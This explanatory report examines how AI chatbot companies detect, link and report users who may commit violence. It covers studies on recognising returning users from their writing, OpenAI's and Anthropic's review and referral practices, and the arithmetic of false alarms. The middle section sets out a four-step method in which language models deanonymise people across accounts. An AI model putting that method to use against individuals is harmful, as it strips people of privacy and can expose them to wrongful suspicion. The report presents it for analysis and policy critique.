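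The 64% figure comes from a closed-set test, in which every message was written by a known user. A company looking for banned users doesn't know whether a new user is one of them. When Patel and colleagues added unknown users and set a word-based system to accept only one in 1,000 of them, it recognised 3.4% of the messages from known users, a likelihood ratio of 34. If one new user in 1,000 were a banned person returning, a match would raise the odds that the user was one of them to about 1 to 30, and the system would miss more than 96% of banned users' messages.

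Even these results may slightly overstate how well returning users can be recognised. WildChat has no usernames, so Patel and colleagues treated each network address as one user. They argue that this makes the task harder, since several people can share an address and one person can have several. But they selected the most active addresses, and some heavy users send the same template repeatedly. The filters they describe don't remove these repeats, which are much easier to recognise than ordinary messages.

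Writing style might be more useful after other evidence has narrowed the search. One of the word-based systems was right 62% of the time with 1,034 candidates and 77% with 100. A household has perhaps four candidates. The study did not test relatives, but a modest signal could be enough to tell which of two brothers was using a shared tablet.

#### Whole conversations

Some services pass on people's prompts to an AI company without their names or network addresses. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the company could still recognise those people from its records of their earlier conversations. A company would have to do essentially the same thing to recognise a banned user who returns.

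They used a newer version of WildChat, with 172,509 conversations from 25,357 users, and a smaller collection from programmers who work with AI coding agents. Unlike Patel and colleagues, they removed many near-duplicates, most of which came from bots. They turned each conversation into an embedding and looked for the closest conversation with a known author. In one case, the program correctly matched two conversations that were five months apart, out of more than 40,000 candidates.

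Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that the program wrongly matched 10% of unknown users to somebody. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the programmers, but for only about 10% of the WildChat users. The result for programmers comes from only about 30 people. Programmers may be easier to recognise because they return to the same project, and they each had nearly four times as many conversations as the WildChat users.

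A 10% chance of exposure is alarming for privacy, and random guessing would have linked no more than 1% of WildChat users. But the program would be poor at finding banned users. If 1,000 of them returned among 100,000 new users, it would correctly link about 100 and wrongly link about 10,000 newcomers.

Accuracy fell as more time passed between the known and unknown conversations. Using more old data didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it also added more candidates. A company that wants to recognise a banned user by their writing therefore has its best chance soon after the ban, when the new account still contains little text.

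#### Language models as investigators

A language model can also look for facts about a person, such as a job, a home town or an unusual hobby. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on Reddit. They split each user's comments into an earlier and a later profile, discarded the year of comments between them and tried to match the two profiles. This resembles the search for someone who abandoned one account and later opened another.

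The method has four steps:

1. A model summarises the revealing details in each profile.
2. A program turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the 15 most similar candidates.
3. The model from the first step reads those candidates' summaries and picks the best match.
4. Another model compares the proposed matches with each other, two at a time, to rank them from most to least convincing.

The method found about a third of the users at 99% precision when matching 5,000 profiles against 10,000 candidates. An older method that compared only which Reddit communities people had posted in found almost nobody, even at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues used models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Today's models are stronger, so a repeat of the test would probably find more users.

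A model has less text to match on in chats than in the Reddit profiles, which contained up to hundreds of comments. The median WildChat conversation contains 45 words from the user. When Lermen and colleagues matched people by the films they discussed, the method found 3% of those with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more, at 90% precision. Pham and colleagues' early attempts to re-rank their matches between chats with language models also brought no improvement.

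In the main Reddit test, every profile had a match somewhere. Lermen and colleagues therefore also worked out what happens when matches are rare, using this formula:

*precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)*

Here π is the share of searched profiles that have a match. Of those, TPR is the share the method matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of profiles without a match for which the method still names someone.

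The paper reports that a simpler version of the method still finds 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision when only one profile in 10,000 has a match. The evidence for this is weak, though such accuracy would help a company check new accounts against its list of banned users. These figures require the method to wrongly match no more than about one in a million unmatched profiles. The test contained only 5,000 such profiles, so it couldn't measure an error rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would still show no errors more than a third of the time, but precision with one match per 10,000 profiles would be about 4%.

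A company can avoid some of this difficulty by taking one account that it banned for serious threats and looking for its successor, instead of checking every new account against the banned ones. If the person probably did come back, π is high, and the remaining problem is the number of candidates. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their full method would find about 35% of users at 90% precision among a million candidates. They extrapolated that figure from at most 10,000 candidates and advise readers to allow for large errors. A company could narrow the pool first, for example to accounts opened in the same region after the ban.

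#### From a chat to a name

A company that wants to warn the police about someone using a false name and a throwaway email address may have to work out who the person is. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an AI agent that did this with real chats. The researchers removed names, email addresses and file paths from 30 conversations and gave them to a model with web access. The model narrowed the search by place and employer, then by the person's role and research topic, and identified one person by matching events in the chats to a public career history.

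The researchers had no record of which conversations came from the same user, so nobody could check whether the agent had joined the right ones, though the career history suggests it had. An academic with publications is also much easier to find online than a teenager whose only public trace is a school sports result.

Lermen and colleagues got a similar result when their agent tried to identify scientists from transcripts of interviews with an AI system. Of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Two wrong names out of eleven would be far too many for a police report, unless an investigator used the names only as leads to check.

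### What AI companies disclose

After a serious violation, OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts and take "steps to detect and stop the opening of new accounts". It doesn't explain which identifiers it compares, how closely they must match or how often it links the wrong people. Users can appeal against a ban, for example if OpenAI has mistaken them for a sibling who broke the rules.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed description would help people avoid detection. But OpenAI could publish error rates without revealing its methods. For instance, it could state how many bans were based on a link to another account and how many of those it reversed on appeal.

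OpenAI's reports on organised abuse contain more detail. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes groups of accounts that OpenAI banned together. In one case, the users requested information about Americans and drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones, and they were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably based on the mainland.

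Investigators in this case used timing, language and a shared company name mainly to judge where the group came from. Millions of people write simplified Chinese during mainland business hours, so language and timing could not identify one returning person. The report doesn't explain what first linked the accounts.

Identity checks could make linking much simpler. Pham and colleagues cite Anthropic and OpenAI pages on verification as signs that AI companies often require a real identity for full access. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, a verified identity document has a *u* close to zero, and it would also distinguish between siblings. But it helps only if both the old and the new account were verified, and many people use chatbots without verifying their identity.

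### Warnings between companies

A banned user can also move to another company's service. That company has no earlier account to compare with the new one unless the first company shares information about the user.

Companies already share information about accounts that break their child-safety rules. They do this through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual abuse online. Member companies can share signals such as the email addresses and usernames of these accounts. Other members look for the same details on their own services and decide for themselves what to do. Lantern is probably the best existing model for warnings about violent users, because it covers accounts and not just content.

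The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which several large technology companies founded in 2017, is best known for a shared database of *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, so that companies can recognise a known terrorist video or image without sending each other the file. Hash matching could catch a user who uploads an attacker's video to a chatbot, but not someone who types out a plan in their own words, because no other company has seen that text.

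Companies also pass on leads directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared indicators with other companies and the authorities.

OpenAI didn't reveal what the lead contained, so it is unclear whether WhatsApp supplied phone numbers, message texts or something else. Leads about fraud are also easier to share than leads about violent intent. A scam network writes to hundreds of people on other services, leaves phone numbers and websites behind, and has often already committed a crime. Someone who tells a chatbot they want to kill a former manager may have contacted nobody and done nothing illegal.

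It isn't publicly clear whether AI companies have a comparable channel for violent intent. OpenAI's privacy policy would allow one. In April 2026, OpenAI described whom it may contact about users at risk of harming themselves or others. It mentioned the police, parents and a planned feature for trusted contacts, but not other AI companies or social platforms.

Such a channel would also spread mistakes. If one company confused two brothers and shared the wrong one's email address, every company that received the warning could treat him as a threat, and none of them would have the original chats to check. A warning would be safer if the first company stated how confident it was in the link and the second looked for its own evidence before acting.

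## From a flag to a police report

A flag only prompts a person to look, even when it draws on several sessions or linked accounts. People at the company decide whether to dismiss the case, restrict the user or call the police. On 28 April 2026, two months after its letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI described how it makes those decisions.

### OpenAI's review stages

After software flags an exchange, a trained reviewer examines it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because software can detect a worrying sign without determining what the user meant. Reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they see confidential.

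The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate it for closer review. OpenAI asks reviewers whether the activity violates its policies "and/or" suggests that the user may commit violence, so a user can be a concern without having broken a rule. For example, a man who writes that he is afraid of what he might do to his brother tonight isn't asking for help with violence, but a reviewer could still escalate his case.

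Only some cases go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Considering the same factors in every case should make their decisions more consistent. OpenAI has not published its criteria, so outsiders can't compare them with an instrument such as TRAP-18. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. It is unclear whether they read the conversations themselves or rely on an investigator's summary, which would leave out anything the investigator missed.

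The case may then end in a ban, a referral to police, or both. OpenAI aims to ban a user as soon as it finds a serious enough violation. Most bans for violence don't lead to a referral, which requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The April description leaves out how long each stage may take, how many cases reach it and who makes the final decision. The last omission matters because the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are partly about whether executives overruled investigators who wanted to call the police.

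### What "imminent" and "credible" exclude

OpenAI has not published definitions of "credible" or "imminent". In ordinary use, a threat is credible if there is good reason to think the person means it and could carry it out. That excludes fiction, jokes and most outbursts. A threat is imminent if the harm could come soon, which excludes vague talk about "someday" and plans for a distant date.

| Invented message | Credible? | Imminent? |
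|---|---|---|
| A man who has described his rifle in detail writes that he is driving to his ex-wife's house | Yes | Yes |
| A student who has been collecting weapons describes a plan to attack a graduation ceremony in ten months | Yes | No |
| A player who has just lost an online match writes that he will kill his teammate tonight | Probably not | Yes, if he means it |
| A tenant writes that someone should teach his landlord a lesson one day | No | No |

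The student is the hardest case for a company that takes both words literally. Attackers in the FBI and German studies had often begun planning or shown their intent well before the attack. A company that applies a strict test of imminence won't alert the police during most of that time, when relatives, doctors or officers have the best chance to change the outcome. The argument for a strict test is that many people who talk about a distant attack presumably never attempt one, and the police can't treat them all as emergencies.

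OpenAI worded its threshold almost the same way in 2025 and 2026. The main change is that the user has to reveal less to meet it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had found no credible and imminent *planning* in June 2025, whereas the April 2026 description refers to a *risk*. A reviewer can find planning only if the user describes it, but can infer a risk even if the user never states a target, means and timing. However, Mother Jones reported that the 2025 threshold also concerned a risk, so OpenAI may have changed how staff apply the test more than how it is worded.

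Linking sessions is more useful under the newer criteria because reviewers are allowed to infer some of the target, means and timing. They can, for example, take the target from a session in March and the means from one in May. If a user had to state all three, the evidence would usually come from one explicit conversation.

Inference also makes mistakes more likely. When a user hasn't named a date, reviewers must judge imminence from behaviour, such as the growing desperation that threat assessors call "last resort", or a sudden burst of questions about one place. Few investigators would want to wait for a date before reporting a user who has bought a gun, given away his belongings and started asking about the same school every day, but two careful investigators could easily disagree about milder cases.

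### Responses short of a referral

OpenAI has several milder responses and announced more on 30 October 2026. The table shows what triggers each one and whether OpenAI was using it by early December.

| Response | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Stricter answers** | Recent chats show warning signs of possible violence | Announced in October; safety summaries have done something similar since May |
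| **Ending a chat** | The user fixates on violence or on seriously harming someone | Announced in October |
| **Pausing an account** | ChatGPT has ended several of the user's chats over violence | Announced in October |
| **Telling parents about a ban** | OpenAI deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence | In use since July |
| **Telling parents about a pause** | OpenAI pauses a linked teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence | In development |
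| **Telling a trusted contact** | An adult who has chosen a contact may need extra support | Announced in April as coming soon |
| **Ban** | The user commits a serious violation | In use |

OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin rolling out "in the next few weeks", according to Bot Mutiny. Five weeks later, there appeared to be no public confirmation that ChatGPT had started ending chats over violence or that OpenAI had started pausing accounts. The alert to parents about a pause is further off, since OpenAI was still working on it in October, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

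The chatbot can give stricter answers immediately, and doing so by mistake does fairly little harm, since a hunter who gets a vague answer about rifles can look elsewhere. Ending a chat sends the user a stronger signal, but it also ends any attempt to calm them down. OpenAI is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on these automated steps. OpenAI could usefully test whether users come back calmer or angrier after a chat is ended.

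A parent can do things that a chatbot company can't, such as lock up a gun the same evening. But the alert works only if the family has linked its accounts, and the parent may be in danger too, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother was. OpenAI presented the trusted contact as a way to support adults in distress and did not say that it would cover threats to others. A user who plans violence may also choose a friend who shares his grievance as the contact.

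#### Limits that apply to everyone

Some of the October measures do not depend on a flag. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain which weapons the attacker used or how he got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected the victims and how to recognise warning signs.

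OpenAI will also restrict teenagers' access to practical information on weapons and security systems, even when their questions seem harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

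Withholding some details about past attackers from every user requires no judgement about intent, so a false cover story doesn't get around it. It also keeps those details from historians, students and journalists, who almost always have a good reason to ask. Still, interest in past attackers is such a weak sign of violent intent that withholding some details makes more sense than flagging everyone who is curious.

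### What strike systems can teach

OpenAI's plan to pause an account after several ended chats resembles the strike systems of social platforms. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation. After that, a first strike blocks uploads for one week, a second within 90 days blocks them for two weeks, and a third in the same 90 days terminates the channel. Meta made its system more lenient in 2023. Most Facebook users now get only warnings and explanations for their first six strikes, and a one-day block on posting at the seventh. The block grows to 30 days at the tenth, and strikes expire after a year.

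A strike system is a simple form of aggregation in which each strike expires after a fixed period. It suits people who break rules out of carelessness, because they learn the rule and have time to change. But it doesn't weigh how dangerous each violation is, so someone who posts ten insults collects more strikes than someone who posts one realistic plan to kill a classmate. Both platforms can therefore also remove an account immediately for a severe violation.

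An AI company needs the same shortcut, so that an alarming first chat still goes straight to a human reviewer. If review began only after the third ended chat, the company would lose the time since the first. The count should therefore add to the other routes to review, not replace them. Ended chats also need expiry dates, because three in one week could be an energy burst, while three in two years may mean very little.

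### Does a ban make anyone safer?

Critics of bans can point to Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI lost track of the user after it closed her first account. A ban doesn't resolve a user's grievance or take away their guns. It also ends the chatbot's chances to calm the user down, and it may feel like another rejection to someone who has already had many. Schools face a similar choice over expulsion. In its 2018 guide to threat assessment in schools, the U.S. Secret Service warned that removing a student from school does not eliminate the risk and may make the student harder to monitor.

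The argument for a ban is that a dangerous user may be getting real help from the model, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly did. A company that leaves such an account open to monitor it is relying on its model to refuse any further harmful requests. If no reviewer reads the later sessions, the company risks helping an attacker without learning anything from the open account.

The disagreement shrinks when the company refers the user to the police. Its own ability to watch him then matters less, because officers can visit him, talk to his family and check for weapons. A ban does the most damage when a case is serious enough to close the account but falls just short of a referral. In those cases, a company could leave the account open for a limited time, make the chatbot strict about anything related to violence, and have a named reviewer read new sessions. This takes staff time and means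 secretly watching someone who has not met the threshold for a police report. The alternative is to ban the user and search seriously for a new account, but its success depends on how well the company can link accounts.

### OpenAI's referral count

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. If ChatGPT had a billion users, that would be about one user in five million.

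Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, listed what OpenAI left out when it published the figure:

- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
- how many concerned threats to specific people and how many concerned broader plots
- how many led to arrests or charges
- the totals for earlier quarters
- the number of users or conversations from which the cases came

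Without earlier totals, nobody can tell whether OpenAI became more willing to call the police after Tumbler Ridge. A rise in referrals could also come from better detection or more users. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to publish the number of cases at each stage. For example, if reviewers sent the same share of flagged cases to the police as before, referrals would have risen because more cases were flagged, not because the threshold for referral was lower.

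OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support, one about an arrest in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. These two cases, which OpenAI chose from more than 200, show that some reports lead to police action, but not how often.

The authorities sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, so the company now seems to approach the police about danger far more often than the police approach it. In the same six months, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting centre for child sexual exploitation, which is roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals. The difference is partly legal and arises partly because software can recognise a known abuse image with near certainty, whereas every referral over violence requires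 a judgement about what someone will do. The CyberTipline figures also show that OpenAI can publish regular counts of sensitive reports without exposing anyone.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing specific figures, such as the number of referrals by country, bans or chats that ChatGPT ended automatically, so the report could be anything from a real audit to a selection of successes.

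### What other companies promise

Most companies state, usually in a privacy policy, that they may share data with the authorities. These statements set the outer limit of what a company may do, but they don't specify when a reviewer should contact the authorities. OpenAI's April description comes closer to a referral threshold, although it leaves the key words undefined.

The table's entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) and Character.AI (whose users chat with invented characters) paraphrase policies from 2025. Most of these policies cover user data in general, not only chats.

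| Company | Published ground for telling the authorities | Must the harm be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes |
| **Anthropic** | Preventing serious harm to a person or to property | No |
| **Google** | Preventing death or serious physical harm | No |
| **Microsoft** | Helping to prevent death or serious injury | No |
| **Meta** | Preventing death or imminent bodily harm | For injuries, yes |
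| **xAI, Character.AI** | Protecting people's safety, in general terms | No |

The broader wording doesn't prove that these companies report more people. Google could have broad permission to report and rarely use it. The companies may prefer loose wording because it lets them act in unforeseen cases, and because a court could hold them to a precise public threshold.

Anthropic has published two tests for sharing user data. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows sharing when the company believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*). Its rules on government requests contain a narrower emergency exception, which requires possible "imminent physical harm or death" and a chance that prompt disclosure could avert it. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly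 Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) treats the narrower exception as the test Anthropic applied in the Florida case. But that exception is for government requests, and Anthropic started the Florida case itself, so the broader privacy policy may be the rule that applied.

### Anthropic's police reports in 2026

#### The Florida case

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. At 1:07 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had gotten a new gun that day.

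Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The messages were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the local station WINK News, added that the company had judged the threat credible. Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge for a written threat, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

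Anthropic did not need to link many signs of violent intent to find this case. The first message named a target and sounded immediate, and the second, sent 20 hours later, mentioned a weapon and sounded desperate. If the quotations are accurate, the messages would probably have met even a strict test for an imminent threat.

It is harder to say whether the threats were credible. People write things in diaries that they would never do, and the sheriff's office learned of the threat only when Anthropic passed it on, so she was not trying to frighten anyone there. But the reviewers could not see into her home, and the message about a new gun made it riskier to assume that she was only venting. The arrest and the charge show how the authorities treated the messages but not whether she would have attacked.

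#### Threats against Anthropic itself

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. An Anthropic spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that this was "our safeguards process working as intended". The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

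More than three days passed between the message and the notice. Anthropic either acted slowly on a threat it thought was imminent or reported one it didn't think was imminent, as its privacy policy allows. The flag may also have waited over the weekend for a reviewer. That delay would be due to staffing rather than the threshold for reporting, and a company that wants to stop attacks within hours needs reviewers on nights and weekends.

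In another case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters in a chat with Claude. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). The distance alone made an immediate attack in San Francisco unlikely, but a reviewer can't always tell where someone will be a week later.

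According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), Anthropic filed at least nine police reports during 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in Claude conversations. The company gave police identifying information even when its security staff doubted that a threat was credible.

If that is right, Anthropic has applied a lower threshold to threats against itself than OpenAI's rule would require. It has reasonable grounds to do so, because an employer has to protect its staff and its reviewers already know that the target exists. Brinsa also notes that days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby, where he said that an executive would be killed. But a stranger threatened by a user deserves the same care as an executive. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic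 gives it, because they mostly hear about its reports through police records and arrests.

The public counts show how patchy this information is. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August. Brinsa, writing on 1 December, knew of two reports by Anthropic. Brinsa mainly objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold or what happens to conversations that fall below it. Anthropic could disclose much of this without helping anyone avoid detection.

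### How social platforms decide on emergencies

Meta's rules on violence require it to tell careless talk from a credible threat. Reviewers consider the language and context of a post, and may also consider how publicly visible the target is and what risks they already face. The company removes the content and works with the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

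Facebook has more experience with emergency referrals in suicide cases. Since 2017, its software has searched posts and live videos for signs that someone may be about to harm themselves. The software ranks cases so reviewers see the most urgent first, and specially trained staff decide whether to contact local emergency services. In the first month, Facebook worked with emergency services on more than 100 welfare checks prompted by this detection. OpenAI, by contrast, chose not to refer self-harm cases to the police.

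Snap, which runs Snapchat, reports apparent threats to life to the police on its own initiative, and gives school shooting threats, bomb threats and missing people as examples. Google's policy has a similar list. Such examples help reviewers by replacing an abstract term with familiar situations. But they favour threats that are easy to recognise as emergencies, such as a bomb threat with an address. Neither list includes slower signs, such as a year of growing hatred for a former colleague.

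A reviewer at Facebook may also see how friends reacted to a post and whether the person uses a real name. A reviewer at OpenAI usually has only the user's own words, which makes it harder to judge whether they are true.

### A borderline case

The man in the invented example blamed his former manager in March, asked about the staff entrance of an office building in April and asked about the waiting period for a rifle in May. At two in the morning in mid-June, he tells the chatbot that he has picked up the rifle, that his sister is taking his dog and that soon none of this will matter, but he doesn't mention the manager.

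A classifier may well flag the June session as a possible suicide. That label could determine the outcome, because a reviewer who expects a suicide case has less reason to look for a target. A user can be a danger to both themselves and others, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter was.

Suppose the reviewer does read the earlier sessions and sees that the building mentioned in April has the same address as the manager's workplace mentioned in March, a match no automated system had detected. The man never threatened anyone or asked for help with an attack, so he has not broken any obvious rule and there is little basis for a ban. But the reviewer can still escalate the case because the man may commit violence.

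The investigators now have a target they inferred, a weapon he mentioned himself and no date beyond "soon". Giving away the dog and saying that nothing will matter both look like last-resort behavior. But he has not mentioned the manager for three months, he may have gone to the building to collect his belongings, and people give up dogs for many reasons. The case would probably fail the test that O'Leary described for June 2025, because he has revealed no planning, but it could meet the April 2026 criteria.

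The chatbot can still ask him what he means by "soon". Suppose he answers that he starts work at a hunting lodge in Alaska on the first of July and can't bring the dog. That would explain the rifle, the dog and his mood. If he has also spent weeks asking about jobs and flights to Alaska, the investigators can reasonably close the case. If he made up the job on the spot, the rest of his history probably won't fit it.

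If he replies that it no longer matters, a referral is the better choice. The police can find out whether he has a rifle and talk to his sister. A visit from an officer with mental health training would help in either case, whether he is planning a murder or a suicide. The report should give the four messages with their dates and mark the link between the building and the manager as OpenAI's inference. It should also include the innocent explanations, because otherwise the officers will meet him knowing only the alarming part of his record.

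If the investigators decide against a referral, they could have someone read his new sessions every day for the next two weeks, as long as he still has the account.

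## How many false alarms, and whom they hurt

If investigators refer a man like the one with the rifle and the dog, the chance that they are right depends partly on how many harmless users show the same signs. Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector flags mostly harmless people.

### One billion users, 100 attackers

This example assumes a chatbot with a billion users, 100 of whom plan a mass attack in a given year. Both figures are invented, but the second is plausible. The FBI counted 160 public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, or about one a year for every 26 million people. The example uses a rate two to three times higher to allow for other kinds of attack and for plans that never lead to one.

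An automated screen flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. That 0.1% is the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless users it flags by mistake. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

| | Attackers | Harmless users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All users** | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| **After the screen** | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
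| **After human review** | 89 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 113 |

If the company referred everyone left after the review, more than 99% of its referrals would concern people who planned no attack. Even this estimate rests on generous assumptions, because none of the cross-session detectors that researchers have tested on hacking came close to matching both of the screen's assumed figures at once.

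At five minutes each, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours to read, so fewer than 50 people could do it in a year. The main obstacle is how often the reviewers are wrong. For half of the referrals to be real, they could refer only one in 11,000 harmless cases, instead of one in 100.

A second, equally accurate review would leave 80 attackers and 100 harmless users only if its mistakes were independent of the first review's. But two people reading the same ambiguous messages will often make the same mistake. New information, such as the user's answer to a question, should help more than a second reader would.

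The 0.1% has to hold for the whole year, not for each conversation, because mistakes add up over a user's conversations. A company that publishes a false-positive rate should therefore state whether the rate is per message, per conversation or per person.

### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

Researchers might test the same screen on 1,000 attackers and 1,000 harmless users. It would flag 990 of the attackers and one harmless user, so its precision would be 99.9%. On the service's billion users, its precision is about 0.01%. The screen's error rates are the same in both cases, but precision falls because the service has 10 million harmless users for every attacker, compared with one in the test.

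Recall and the false-positive rate stay roughly the same between a test and real use if the people in the test resemble real users. Precision also depends on how common attackers are, so Magnet's precision of about 95% on a balanced test set doesn't show what its precision would be on ordinary traffic.

A small test can't establish a very low false-positive rate. If a screen flags none of 1,000 harmless users, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3 million people wrongly flagged in a billion.

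"Accuracy" is even harder to interpret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes a European commissioner who expected software that detects grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, to be 88% accurate before human review. If that means 88% of the flags are right, reviewers could easily cope with the rest. If it means the software classifies 88% of harmless messages correctly, it would wrongly flag 120 million of every billion harmless messages.

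### Commoner crimes and milder responses

Stalking and threats against one person are much more common than mass attacks. In the next table, the screen and reviewers are the same, and only the number of people to be found changes.

| People planning the harm, per billion users | Real cases after review | False cases after review | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| **10,000** | 8,910 | 10,000 | 47% |
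| **100,000** | 89,100 | 10,000 | 90% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Messages from a stalker can look similar to messages from someone who is heartbroken, so the screen might wrongly flag 1% of harmless users instead of 0.1%. In that case, about 100,000 false cases would remain after review, and precision would fall to 47%.

Threats against a named person are also easier to check, because the police can ask that person what has been happening, which they can't do when the target is an unnamed crowd. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. His plan included places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

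OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than in any row of the table. Its reviewers may be much stricter than the invented ones, or its screen may flag far fewer people. Either could mean more missed cases, but we can't tell how many from the count alone.

Much lower precision is acceptable when the response is milder. If the chatbot only gives flagged users less detail about weapons, one harmless user in a thousand gets some unhelpful answers, and 99 of the 100 attackers also get less detail. Pausing a million accounts would be harder to defend, and sending the police to a million homes would be absurd.

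### The fathers who lost their Google accounts

The best-documented false alarms come from scans for child abuse images, not from chats. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed a swelling in his toddler's groin to track it. His wife arranged a video appointment with a doctor, and she sent some of the photos ahead of it because a nurse had asked for pictures. His phone backed the photos up to Google. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) reports that Google's software flagged them as abuse and that Google disabled his account two days after he took them.

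He lost more than a decade of contacts, emails and photos. His phone plan was also with Google, so he lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes he needed to log in to other sites. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files, then concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had trouble telling him because his phone number and email address no longer worked.

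A day after the San Francisco father's trouble began, the same thing happened to a father in Houston, who had taken photos of his son's infection at a paediatrician's request. He was buying a house, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he suddenly changed his email address. The Houston police cleared him once he showed them his messages to the paediatrician.

Human review didn't prevent either mistake. Google's moderators agreed with the software, and the company stood by its decisions even after the police had cleared both men. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco father's photos. A search of the rest of his account had also turned up a video, made six months earlier, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. He couldn't remember the video, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

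That search shows a risk in combining evidence. Once reviewers suspect someone, they read the rest of the record looking for support, and they can mistake an innocent family video for a second sign of abuse. If a chatbot user has been flagged for violence, reviewers could likewise mistake the user's old horror stories for further evidence of violent intent.

#### What happened to the appeals

The San Francisco father appealed twice, the second time with the police report, and Google refused both times. According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, neither father got his account back, although one recovered some of the data Google had given to the police.

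A mother in Colorado got her Google account back after four months, but only once The New York Times had raised the case. She had lost it after her nine-year-old used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), on Michael Tsai's blog, notes that Google had changed its appeals process by the time it restored her account. The blog also quotes the Times' figure of more than 270,000 accounts that Google disabled in 2021 over suspected child abuse material. If 99.9% of those decisions were right, about 270 people, most of them with no newspaper to help, still lost their accounts by mistake.

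No AI company appears to publish how many of its bans for violence it reverses on appeal.

### Arrests and police visits over chats

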